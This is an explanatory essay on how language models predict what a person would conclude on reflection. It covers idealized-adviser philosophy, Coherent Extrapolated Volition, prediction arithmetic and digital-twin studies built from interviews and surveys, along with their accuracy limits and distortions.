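# How a language model's own tendencies shape its account of what a person would conclude on reflection

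## Why a model must fill gaps when it predicts a person's reflective view

A person's reflective view is what they would conclude after learning the relevant facts and considering them carefully, as opposed to what they say now. Philosophers have used the idea for half a century to explain what makes something good for someone, and families use a version of it when they make decisions for a relative who can no longer speak. Researchers can now also apply it using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher can give a model a description of a person, or the transcript of a long interview, and ask what that person would think about a matter they have never discussed.

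No description of a person covers everything, so a model predicting their reflective view must fill the gaps with what it absorbed in training. How much it must fill in depends on the question. Someone's opinion on one tax is a good guide to their opinion on a similar tax, but the model can infer little from it about what they would think of taxation after a year of study.

### Theories of the better-informed self

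According to an idealized adviser theory, a person's good depends on what a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of that person would want for them. The theory is appealing because people often want things out of ignorance or confusion and regret getting them.

Richard Brandt developed an early relative of the view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He hoped to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person would rationally desire, and he tested desires by a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. As James Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts a desire by calling the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment. A desire counts as rational if it would survive this process or result from it. Brandt barred several things that real therapists use, including their own prestige, evaluative language,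 rewards and induced relaxation, because any of them could introduce someone else's values.

Sennett objects that Brandt's test of whether a desire is rational depends entirely on how one individual's psychology responds. By Brandt's definition, a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers and still has the craving has a rational desire, and Brandt accepted results of that kind. For predicting a reflective view, this dependence on the individual matters more than the objection. If most people would lose the craving on learning the facts, that is evidence that this eater would too, but it does not make it true.

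In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton recast the test as advice from an idealized version of the person. He imagined giving an actual person, A, full knowledge of A's own body, mind, circumstances and history, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He called the result A+. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's actual position. This can differ from what A+ wants for itself. For example, A+ already has all the information and needs no more, but may well want A, who lacks it, to look for more.

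Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Almost any dehydrated traveller would get the same advice, so a forecaster could predict it knowing almost nothing about Lonnie. In another of Railton's cases, an undergraduate who had expected to become a mathematician takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits the student better. A forecaster could not have reached that answer by averaging over undergraduates. Railton expected the widest agreement about what is desirable where people are most alike, for instance in their basic motives.

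Railton gave two tentative reasons for thinking there is a definite fact about what A+ would want. First, people can often say how a small change in someone's beliefs would change their desires, and a large change might consist of many small ones, provided their order makes no difference in the end (a big "if", Railton admits). Second, beliefs and desires vary together across people: those who want very different careers or ways of life tend to believe different things. With a general theory of that pattern and the facts about A, one could work out A's informed desires without imagining A+. Nobody has written down such a theory, but a language model trained on the writing of millions of people may contain a rough version of it, which is one reason to take its predictions of reflective views seriously.

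Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also treats the idealized self as an adviser, and holds that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would converge on desiring it. If they did converge, a predictor could largely ignore the individual's record and look for the best-supported answer. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that the original argument for convergence failed. Two excellent philosophers might carefully weigh each other's premises and still disagree, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist, who grounds morality in principles that people could justify to one another. Smith had found no way to tell whose premises were credible without presupposing the answer. Smith now tries to derive shared conclusions from the nature of agency instead. Whether or not that succeeds, finding the best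 argument does not establish what a particular person would conclude.

Zhuang (2025) separately questions whether Railton's analysis can explain why what a person would want if fully informed should have any authority over the actual person. The answer affects whether anyone should act on a reflective view, but finding out what that view is remains difficult either way.

### Extrapolated volition

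*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed something close to an idealized adviser as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. The imaginary Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that people skip the extrapolation and say that Fred wants box B.

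Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and gives him a harder question, what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might end up writing any of several different programs. Today's Fred might not recognize the person who wrote the program. Yudkowsky calls this gap between the present Fred and the later one *distance*. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At long distance, the conclusion would be incomprehensible to him as he is now. The essay also allows for *spread*, where the extrapolation could have several outcomes, and *muddle*, where the person's wishes contradict one another.

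Under the full proposal, the AI would act on humanity's "wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more the people we wish we were, and had matured further together. In a remark quoted on the LessWrong page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what it extrapolates. Participants in online discussions of AI safety have since suggested a version for one person, which instructs the AI to do "what I would have wanted you to do". Even if engineers could make a machine pursue exactly that, it would still have to use a record of the person and its own general knowledge to work out what the person would have wanted.

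Yudkowsky pointed out that a process can be called extrapolation without extrapolating anything. His example is a procedure that imagines replacing a person, Fred, with a potted plant and reads an answer from the waving leaves. His essay also cautions that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at it and too fond of running other people's lives. It adds that an early AI that finds the extrapolation too chaotic should leave the problem open and call a programmer rather than guess, whereas a language model asked for a number between 0 and 100 will ordinarily give one.

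### How a language model simulates someone

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the step. The training text comes from people with different beliefs, temperaments and aims, and these affect what each person writes next. A model therefore predicts better if it infers from the opening lines what sort of person the writer is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, says the underlying model can simulate many different characters, like an actor or author with a vast repertoire. Later training draws out and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users meet, and this has side effects on how the model represents everyone else.

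To simulate a real person, a researcher places a persona in the prompt, which may be a few demographic facts or many pages of interview, and then asks the question. Statisticians call this conditioning. The model has no access to the person. It continues the text in a way that fits the description, and an ideal predictor doing this would in effect average over everybody who might fit:

P(answer | persona) = Σ P(answer | person) × P(person | persona)

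The sum runs over possible people. For each person, the last term is the probability that the description belongs to them, and the term before it is the probability that they would give the answer. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", which fits millions of people who disagree about nearly everything. A two-hour interview fits far fewer. But people who gave the same interview could still reach different conclusions after a year of reading. When the model predicts those conclusions, both terms depend on its prior, meaning everything it brings from training before anyone tells it about the person.

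A model's prior is probably weakest when it predicts a person's reflective view. Anthis and colleagues point out that internet text reflects what people say online more than what they do in the world. It probably contains even fewer cases in which the same person writes down a view, studies the matter thoroughly, and then writes down their view again.

### The arithmetic of an uncertain prediction

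In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much of a prediction should come from the person. Suppose everyone answers two questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and a forecaster knows a person's answer to the first and wants to predict their answer to the second. Call the average human answer to a question its item mean. Let x be the person's first answer minus its item mean, and let y be their second answer minus its item mean. Across people, x and y have the same standard deviation, s, and their correlation is r. When r is 1, x determines y completely, and when r is 0, x doesn't help in a linear prediction of y.

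The forecaster multiplies x by some number b and uses the result as a guess at y. Over many people, the average squared error of that guess is

s² × [(b − r)² + 1 − r²]

The choice of b affects only the first term in the brackets, and that term vanishes when b equals r. So the best prediction of the person's departure from the new question's item mean is r times the known departure x, and adding that mean gives the predicted answer. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the prediction lies closer to the average than the person's known answer did. The same reasoning holds with many known answers, except that r becomes the correlation between the new answer and the best weighted combination of the old ones. A richer record improves the prediction because it raises this correlation.

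If someone is 20 points above average on the known question, the best prediction for the new one is 16 points above average at r = 0.8, 8 points at r = 0.4, and 2 points at r = 0.1. Suppose the new question is about a reflective view, and people's answers after reflection would average 55, but the model centres its prediction on 70, its default answer when it knows nothing about the person.

| Correlation | Predicted departure | Prediction from the true average, 55 | Prediction from the model's default, 70 |
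|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 71 | 86 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 63 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 57 | 72 |

The wrong centre adds 15 points to the prediction in every row, but the effect of the person's own record varies. At 0.8 the record moves the prediction by 16 points, slightly more than the model's error, while at 0.1 it moves it by only 2. Someone 20 points *below* average would then get 68, so two people with opposite views receive nearly the same forecast, and both forecasts are well above where either person is likely to end up. A researcher who checked only whether the model ranked people in the right order would miss the problem, because adding 15 points to everyone's prediction doesn't change the ranking.

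A model may be right to shrink its predictions for different people toward the average as the questions get harder. Suppose a forecaster instead carries the full 20 points over to the new question. This sets b to 1 and gives an average squared error of 2s²(1 − r). At r = 0.8 that is 0.40s², close to the best possible 0.36s². At r = 0.1 it is 1.8s², while predicting the average for everyone gives an error of s². Whenever the correlation is below one half, carrying over the person's full known departure from the average produces a larger error than ignoring it.

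All of this assumes that the forecaster has the right average. A survey can measure the average answer to an ordinary question, but nobody has measured the average view people would hold only after learning everything relevant and thinking it through, so the model must supply that figure. Using today's average still assumes that reflection would move opinion as much one way as the other. The correlation and the spread are also unobserved. If reflection halved the spread of people's answers, the right prediction at r = 0.8 would be 8 points above average instead of 16.

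The formula describes a good prediction, however a system arrives at it. A language model does not carry out this calculation when it answers, and it can rely on a persona too much or too little.

### What can fill the gap

A persona might describe a retired farmer in some detail but include nothing about whether cities should close their centres to cars. Suppose that people in general average 55 in favour, that the model associates farmers with an answer of 20, and that it answers 70 when given no persona. The model could centre its prediction on any of these numbers, but they differ in how well justified they are.

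A forecaster with no other relevant information should centre a prediction on the *human average*. If farmers differ from other people on the question, the true average among farmers is a better centre for predicting a farmer's view.

A *group stereotype* looks similar from outside. Anthis and colleagues treat a stereotype as a combination of inaccuracy about a group and too little variety within it. They use two occupations to show that accuracy is what counts. Men made up 90% of Fortune 500 executives in 2024, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women in those jobs would be wrong. So would one in which most American pharmacists were men, since 60% are now women, although the job was once mainly male. Explicit labels in a prompt can make stereotyping worse. Mentioning someone's ethnicity may steer the model towards text *about* ethnicity, such as a blog post on race, rather than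 text by people of that background. Training on users' ratings may also reward the model for treating each person as the most typical member of their group.

The last candidate for filling the gap is the *model's own stance*. Anthis and colleagues report a game in which each of two players names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models playing the part of human subjects almost always chose 19 or 20. On questions of value, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) examined about 150,000 queries to language models and 95,000 human responses. A model's answers vary when researchers repeat a question, so its values are better described as a distribution than as a single point, but the values of advanced models cluster around a narrow, idealized core.

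That last finding is a particular problem for reflective views. One might expect careful thought to lead a person to an idealized answer, so such an answer will seem plausible from almost anyone. A model asked what the farmer would conclude about cars on reflection may in effect work out what it would defend as the right conclusion, then attribute that to the farmer. On ordinary questions, researchers can detect this by asking the model without a persona, surveying real people, and checking which of the two results the simulated answers resemble. On a reflective question they have no survey to compare against, so they can't tell from a centre of 70 alone whether the model has estimated where people would end up or given its own opinion.

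### Counterfactual distance

The danger grows with counterfactual distance, which is how far a question or situation is from anything the person has answered or lived through. This distance concerns the evidence, unlike Yudkowsky's distance, which concerns how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person as they are now. Counterfactual distance increases in steps.

Suppose a resident has told an interviewer at length why they oppose a new bus lane. The smallest extrapolation is to *a new question on a known topic*, such as whether they would support a cycle lane on the same road. The interview is directly relevant, and an interviewer can ask the resident tomorrow. Predicting their view on *a new topic*, such as whether hospitals should share patient records with researchers, is a larger extrapolation. Their opposition to the bus lane is weak evidence, though perhaps of some use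 if the interview revealed a general distrust of officials. A survey can still find the average view by asking other people about hospital records.

*New information* changes the target from what the resident thinks to what they would think after reading how hospitals protect the data and what researchers have learned from it. An ordinary survey no longer supplies the average. Somebody has to inform a sample of people before questioning them. This is possible but costly, and the result holds for the particular information they received. Most tests of simulated people don't include this step. Anthis and colleagues note that researchers have mainly tested simulations on the best-established survey instruments and the most closely studied populations.

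*Long reflection* is the furthest step, and the one that the adviser theories require. Railton suggests reaching A+ through a series of small changes in belief, and the end point becomes harder to predict with each change. Suppose that each stage of the resident's thinking correlates at 0.8 with the one before, and depends on earlier stages only through it. The correlation with the starting point is 0.64 after two stages and about 0.11 after ten, which is close to the bottom row of the table. There may still be a definite fact about where the resident would end up, which was all Railton needed. But a forecaster who had only today's interview would know very little about it, even though each step was fairly predictable.

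An experiment could not easily supply the missing average either. Railton warned that giving people the information and powers they would need may alter the psychology being measured. Participants who spent twenty years reflecting would also have twenty years of other experiences, which could change their views.

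## Survey answers predicted from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Predicting a person's answer to an ordinary survey question is the easiest version of the task, because researchers can ask the person and compare. It is also where the evidence for language models is strongest. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then made a digital twin of each participant, a language model given that person's data and asked to answer as that person.

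The 2024 version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, became known for a figure of 85%. *Conditional Endorsement* and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, both from November 2026, still quote it. The figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the twins got fewer than 85% of answers right. In 2026 the researchers rebuilt every twin with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and corrected several errors in the analysis. Under the revised scoring, the GPT-4o twins built from interviews matched 65.6% of participants' answers.

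### The interviews and the five descriptions

The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. Park and colleagues chose it because other researchers had written it for other purposes, so it wasn't tailored to the questions later used to test the twins. The script starts by asking for the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, work, politics, race, health, religion and money. One model read the 99 scripted questions aloud and another transcribed the replies. After each reply, GPT-4o used its running notes and the most recent part of the conversation to decide whether to move on or ask a follow-up. If someone mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about their favourite trails. It asked roughly 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

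Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. This second round measured test-retest agreement, or how often people give the same answer twice, which is a natural benchmark for predictions of their answers.

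Claude answered the same questions on each participant's behalf, working from one of five descriptions:

- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and ideology)
- a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves
- the participant's answers to other survey questions
- the interview transcript
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The prompt never contained the survey answer that Claude had to predict. For personality, the researchers withheld every item belonging to the same trait.

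An interview can still reveal a survey answer directly if it includes the same question. For example, the GSS and the interview both include a question, in nearly the same words, about whether your mother worked for pay for as long as a year while you were growing up. The researchers therefore had a model compare all 54,694 pairings of GSS and interview questions, checked its judgements by hand, and dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions from the scoring. Including those 27 would have raised the interview twins' score from 69.4% to 72.4%.

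The team registered its comparison of interviews with demographics as data collection began, but added the survey-based, combined and fine-tuned versions and the distortion measures later. Three of its members have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour.

### What counts as a good score

On the 150 remaining questions, random guessing would match 35% of answers, and choosing the sample's most common answer for everyone would match 59.3%. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of a particular task, produced the best predictions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on other participants' data, including those participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict.

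| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy as a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed between commonest answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
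| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The combined twins reach 92% of the retest figure, which sounds close to perfect. But the commonest answer reaches 75% of it while treating everybody alike. A fairer measure starts from that baseline and asks how much of the remaining distance the twin covers:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

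By this measure, the combined twins go about two thirds of the way, and the interview alone goes about half of the way. Demographic facts, which many simulation studies rely on, add almost nothing. Predictions can therefore have a high ratio to retest while reflecting very little about the individual, and the 85% figure has the same weakness.

Predictions can also be more accurate than retest agreement, so it is not a true ceiling. Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 80% of occasions. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Memory, on the other hand, can inflate retest agreement, since people may repeat an answer they remember. Park and colleagues suspect that some did, because their retest correlations exceeded published estimates of the questions' reliability on 108 of the 131 questions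 they could compare. The two-thirds figure is therefore a rough guide, but it is much more informative than 92%.

Correlations across people support a similar conclusion, and a forecaster cannot raise them by giving everyone the popular answer. On questions with ordered options, the combined twins' answers correlate with participants' at 0.64, against 0.76 for the participants' own retest. On yes-or-no questions, the figures are 0.76 and 0.88. The description therefore carries a good deal of information about how a person differs from the average. This is the best available evidence that people's own words help a model predict them at a short counterfactual distance.

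The model's prior also contributes. The researchers trained a conventional statistical classifier for each question, using each person's demographics and other survey answers, and about 840 other participants' answers to the target question. The classifiers scored 72.6%, about the same as the combined twins, which were given nobody's answer to that question. The twins had the interviews, which the classifiers lacked, but they had to rely on Claude's training for how one belief or circumstance tends to go with another, which the classifiers learned from the 840 participants. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the twins draw on the model's psychological and social science expertise as well as on the interview. On familiar survey topics, the model seems to provide a workable substitute for Railton's general theory.

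Fine-tuning added 2.4 points to the combined twins' score. A model fine-tuned the same way with only demographic facts scored 62.2%, so most of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from the interviews and survey answers. How far such training recovers individual differences is a separate question.

### When the twin departs from the model's default

For 200 participants, the researchers also ran Claude with no information about the person. The answers it gave by default hardly varied, and on 83% of the questions Claude gave the same answer all 200 times.

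Simulations built from demographic facts matched this default on 75% of questions and the actual person on only 61%, so they were closer to Claude than to the people they represented. The combined twins matched the default on 64% and the person on 73%. When the record moved a combined twin away from the default, the twin gave the participant's actual answer 67% of the time, while the default would have been right in at most a quarter of those cases.

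When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the content of the interviews mattered far more than the wording.

### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire yields scores on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five scores with the five predicted ones. The average correlation was 0.73 when the predictions were based on demographic facts and 0.86 when they were based on the interview and survey answers together. When participants retook the questionnaire, their two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95.

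But this correlation measures how well a forecast matches the shape of one person's profile, and many profiles have a similar shape. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a forecast that does the same for everyone will score well. The simulations that reached 0.73 were wrong by an average of 0.65 points on the five-point scale, the same error as predicting the sample's mean for every participant. The error was 0.47 for the combined twins and 0.30 for people's own retest. Predicting who scores higher than whom on a given trait is harder, and the interview twins' correlation there was 0.56, against 0.86 for the retest. The twins do add knowledge about individuals, but less than one would infer from comparing 0.86 with 0.95.

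The self-reports did not make predictions of the participants' choices in the games more accurate. With every choice on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographic facts and 0.29 for predictions from the combined record. Predicting the sample mean would give an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Within each game, the combined twins' predictions of who gave or cooperated more correlated with real choices at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 for the retest. No transcript stated how the person would play, and when Claude read the transcripts, it found a basis for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases.

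When the twins had no record to use, their choices stayed close to Claude's default. In the trust game, a player decides how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and may return some. In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. Claude with no persona sent half its money in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game. The combined twins averaged 52% and 56%, whereas real participants averaged 68% and 74%.

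The results were different for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or to profit at the other's expense. By default, Claude cooperated every time. The records lowered the cooperation rate to 70% among the combined twins, much closer to the participants' 64%. But the twins' choices correlated with the participants' at just 0.04, so they gave almost no indication of which people would cooperate.

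### Eight distortions

Digital twins can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent them as a group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions reported in earlier research, including a Columbia University study of twins built from survey answers.

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
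| Spread of answers relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation lying along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
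| Excess of earnings-maximizing choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The fuller record closed 46% to 64% of the gap on the first seven measures, with a median of 53.5% across all eight, but it did not eliminate any of the distortions.

The error in averages is the wrong centre from the earlier arithmetic, and the public GSS provided a better one. On 132 questions from 2022, its published results were closer to the participants' distribution of answers than any set of twins was. A researcher who wants to know what people in general think about a familiar question should therefore use the survey. The twins are better for predicting how individual people's views differ.

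Some of the reduced spread is appropriate, because good forecasts should vary less than the answers they predict. The conventional classifier's predictions had 0.85 of the participants' spread, about the same as the combined twins. The excess correlation between questions is harder to justify. Correlations between answers were 1.74 times their real strength for the twins, compared with 1.45 times for the classifier. The twins' attitudes also followed ideology more closely than real people's do. A twin that has inferred someone's politics will tend to give them the matching view on everything else, and so miss the unexpected combinations of views that many people hold.

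The inflated experimental effects may be the most worrying result for predicting reflective views. Each experiment changed one feature of a situation, such as whether a nursing-home employee had switched patients' medications on purpose. Four of the five produced a clear effect among participants, and the combined twins exaggerated those four by factors of about two to seven. Researchers measure an effect relative to the spread of answers, so the twins' narrower spread explains some of the inflation, but less than half. A model that overestimates how much one changed detail moves people may also overestimate how much new facts would change their minds, though five experiments are too few to settle that.

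Hyper-rationality is the only distortion that did not shrink. It is a simulation's tendency to choose more consistently, or more in line with textbook rationality, than the people it represents. In each game, the researchers identified the choice that would earn the player the most, then measured how much further the twins' average leaned toward that choice than the participants' average did. The reference value of 0.013 comes from the participants' own second round.

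The name may be misleading here. Most of the twins' excess comes from the public goods game, where they contributed less than people did and so kept more for themselves. In the trust game, the most profitable choice was to send everything, because real recipients returned 47% of the tripled sum. The twins sent less than people did, which was less rational by this standard, but the measure leaves this out because it counts only errors toward greater rationality. If the twins tended toward the default of one half, that would explain both results without any calculation of self-interest. When errors in both directions are counted, the combined record did close 42% of the gap, but almost all of that came from the prisoner's dilemma.

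### Whether the interview already contains the answers

An obvious objection is that the interview and the survey cover the same parts of life. Hearing someone talk for two hours about work, politics, religion and health helps a model a great deal in predicting their survey answers on those topics, even if no survey question repeats the wording of an interview question.

Park and colleagues had Claude read the full transcripts for 200 participants and judge whether each one stated or implied the participant's answer to each of the 150 questions. Claude judged that 10.5% of the answers were stated outright and 41.4% were either stated or implied. Some of the inferences are close to deductions. For example, a participant who has been on disability for about 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. Others are looser, such as predicting a view on the death penalty from someone's description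 of themselves as very liberal.

The interview transcripts stated or implied the answer to about 70% of the questions on facts, behaviour and self-description, but only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. Compared with predictions from demographic facts, the interview raised accuracy by 15 points on facts and behaviour and by 21 on self-descriptions, but by only 4 or 5 on attitudes. The first two groups make up about a third of the questions but account for about two thirds of the interview's total gain. The views people reach on reflection are usually attitudes, so the headline figures overstate how well the method predicts them. Adding people's other survey answers raises the gain on attitudes to 8 or 9 points.

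The researchers reply that the twins are meant to retrieve and infer answers, and that doing so does not account for their whole advantage. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview twins still beat demographic simulations by 5 points. This is a good reply, but the model that made the predictions also judged what each transcript implied, and it may have missed clues that it used when answering.

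A smaller test from the original GPT-4o analysis comes closer to asking about a new topic. The researchers built twins of 100 participants from their survey answers. Accuracy was 64.3% when they withheld only the target question and 60.2% when they withheld the entire block of related questions. Always choosing the most common answer achieves 59.3% in the full sample, so withholding the related questions removed most of the benefit of knowing the person. Park and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, saying that rich self-reports would not be worth collecting if the interview covered fashion and the task concerned exercise.

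## Nineteen new studies with twins built from 500 answers

Researchers at Columbia University tested a case close to the one Park and colleagues conceded, where a person's record covers one subject and the question concerns another. They built digital twins from a broad set of questionnaires, then brought the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hotel fees, luxury sweaters and job postings. A model given someone's 500 earlier answers came only slightly closer to their new ones than a model given no information about them, though it was somewhat better at telling people apart.

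### The 500 questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the public dataset behind these twins. The 2,058 participants, all American adults, answered 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth session about two weeks later. Together, the four sessions took nearly two and a half hours on average, a little longer than the interviews in the previous study, but few of the questions invited people to describe their lives. Of the 500 questions, 279 came from personality tests. Others measured reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a particular product at a stated price.

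In a first test, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict people's answers to the pricing questions and to classic experiments on biased judgement. They scored most predictions by how far they were from the real answer, as a share of the scale. For example, if someone chose 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 5 was off by one sixth and scored 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, and the participants' own repeated answers averaged 81.7%, but even random answers scored 59.2%. These percentages aren't comparable with the interview study's, which counted exact matches.

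The average also hid some large errors. One question described a flu that killed 10% of the patients it affected and a vaccine against it that carried a 5% chance of death. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. Most of these experiments are well known, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them, which could make its predictions more accurate here than on unfamiliar material.

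### New studies, same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the participants back between April and June 2025 for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They designed 19 studies and registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to share a particular headline or apply for a particular job. Some studies repeated published experiments, while others used new material. According to the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part in at least one study, and the journal *Science Advances* has accepted the work.

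Each twin received the same version of the questions as its human counterpart. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and instructed it to allow for human biases and limited knowledge. For comparison, they also ran the model with 14 demographic facts about each person, and with an empty persona.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
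|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | about 0 |

The full record raised accuracy by 0.119 over random answers, and the empty persona raised it by 0.105, so almost nine tenths of the improvement came from the model's prior. The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

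In the organ-donation study, the twins correctly predicted 58% of people's decisions about whether to be a donor. Peng and colleagues report this as significantly better than a coin toss, but predicting "donor" for everybody would have been right 59% of the time.

The record also did not help the model estimate what people thought on average. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten people would give an equally good estimate.

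### Two kinds of correlation

The correlations in the table measure whether the twins put people in the right order on a single question. Correlating one person's answers with their twin's across many questions, as the interview study did for personality, can give a much higher number. Suppose Ruth and Omar rate three statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Ruth | Ruth's twin | Omar | Omar's twin |
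|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends should be honest | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Petrol taxes should rise | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traffic jams are enjoyable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Down the columns, Ruth's answers correlate with her twin's at 0.97, and so do Omar's with his. The twins' answers reflect that nearly everyone likes honesty and dislikes traffic jams. But in every row, the twins put Ruth and Omar in the wrong order, and Ruth's answers are identical to those of Omar's twin.

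For a reflective view, the comparison across people matters more. To predict whether Ruth would support a petrol tax after studying it, a model has to capture how she differs from other people on petrol taxes. Correctly predicting that she prefers honesty to traffic jams doesn't help. On the comparison across people, the interview twins that also had survey answers reached 0.64 for questions with ordered options, against 0.197 here. The drop is in the expected direction, but the studies used different models, records and questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of counterfactual distance alone.

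Even the figure of 0.197 may slightly overstate the twins' knowledge of individuals, because a model with no information about anyone still scored 0.080. It could score above zero because participants often saw different versions of a question. In one study, people read different stories and predicted the mood of the next chapter. A model can make different predictions for two people using only the stories they read.

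A higher correlation across people need not bring the predictions closer to the truth. In one study, which asked people how little control they felt they had over their lives, replacing the demographic facts with the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background whose true ratings are 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts predicts 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. With the full record it predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is one point too high for both.

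### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. Some suggest that the model filled a gap with a group stereotype, others that it filled the gap with its own stance.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins were also closer to the empty persona (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the people they represented (0.252). This suggests that the twins lean toward the model's default. That default probably mixes GPT-4.1's own leanings with its guess about a typical respondent, since the prompt for the empty persona still asked for a human's answer.

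"Insufficient" may be the wrong word, because good forecasts should vary less than people do. The study of job preferences allows a direct check, because the researchers calculated how much people's answers differed for each one-point difference between their twins' answers. If the twins were well calibrated, people's answers would also differ by one point, but across eight questions about what people want from an employer, they differed by only 0.11 to 0.68 points. So although the twins varied too little to represent a real population, they still exaggerated the differences between individuals on these questions.

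The evidence for *stereotyping* is clearest in the study of fees, which asked whether the government should regulate how companies set prices. For each step towards the conservative end of a five-point ideology scale, support for regulation fell by 0.44 points among people and by about 0.97 among their twins. The link between conservatism and lower support was real, but the model exaggerated it more than twofold. This is a group stereotype in the sense used earlier, and it persisted even though the model had hundreds of other answers from each person.

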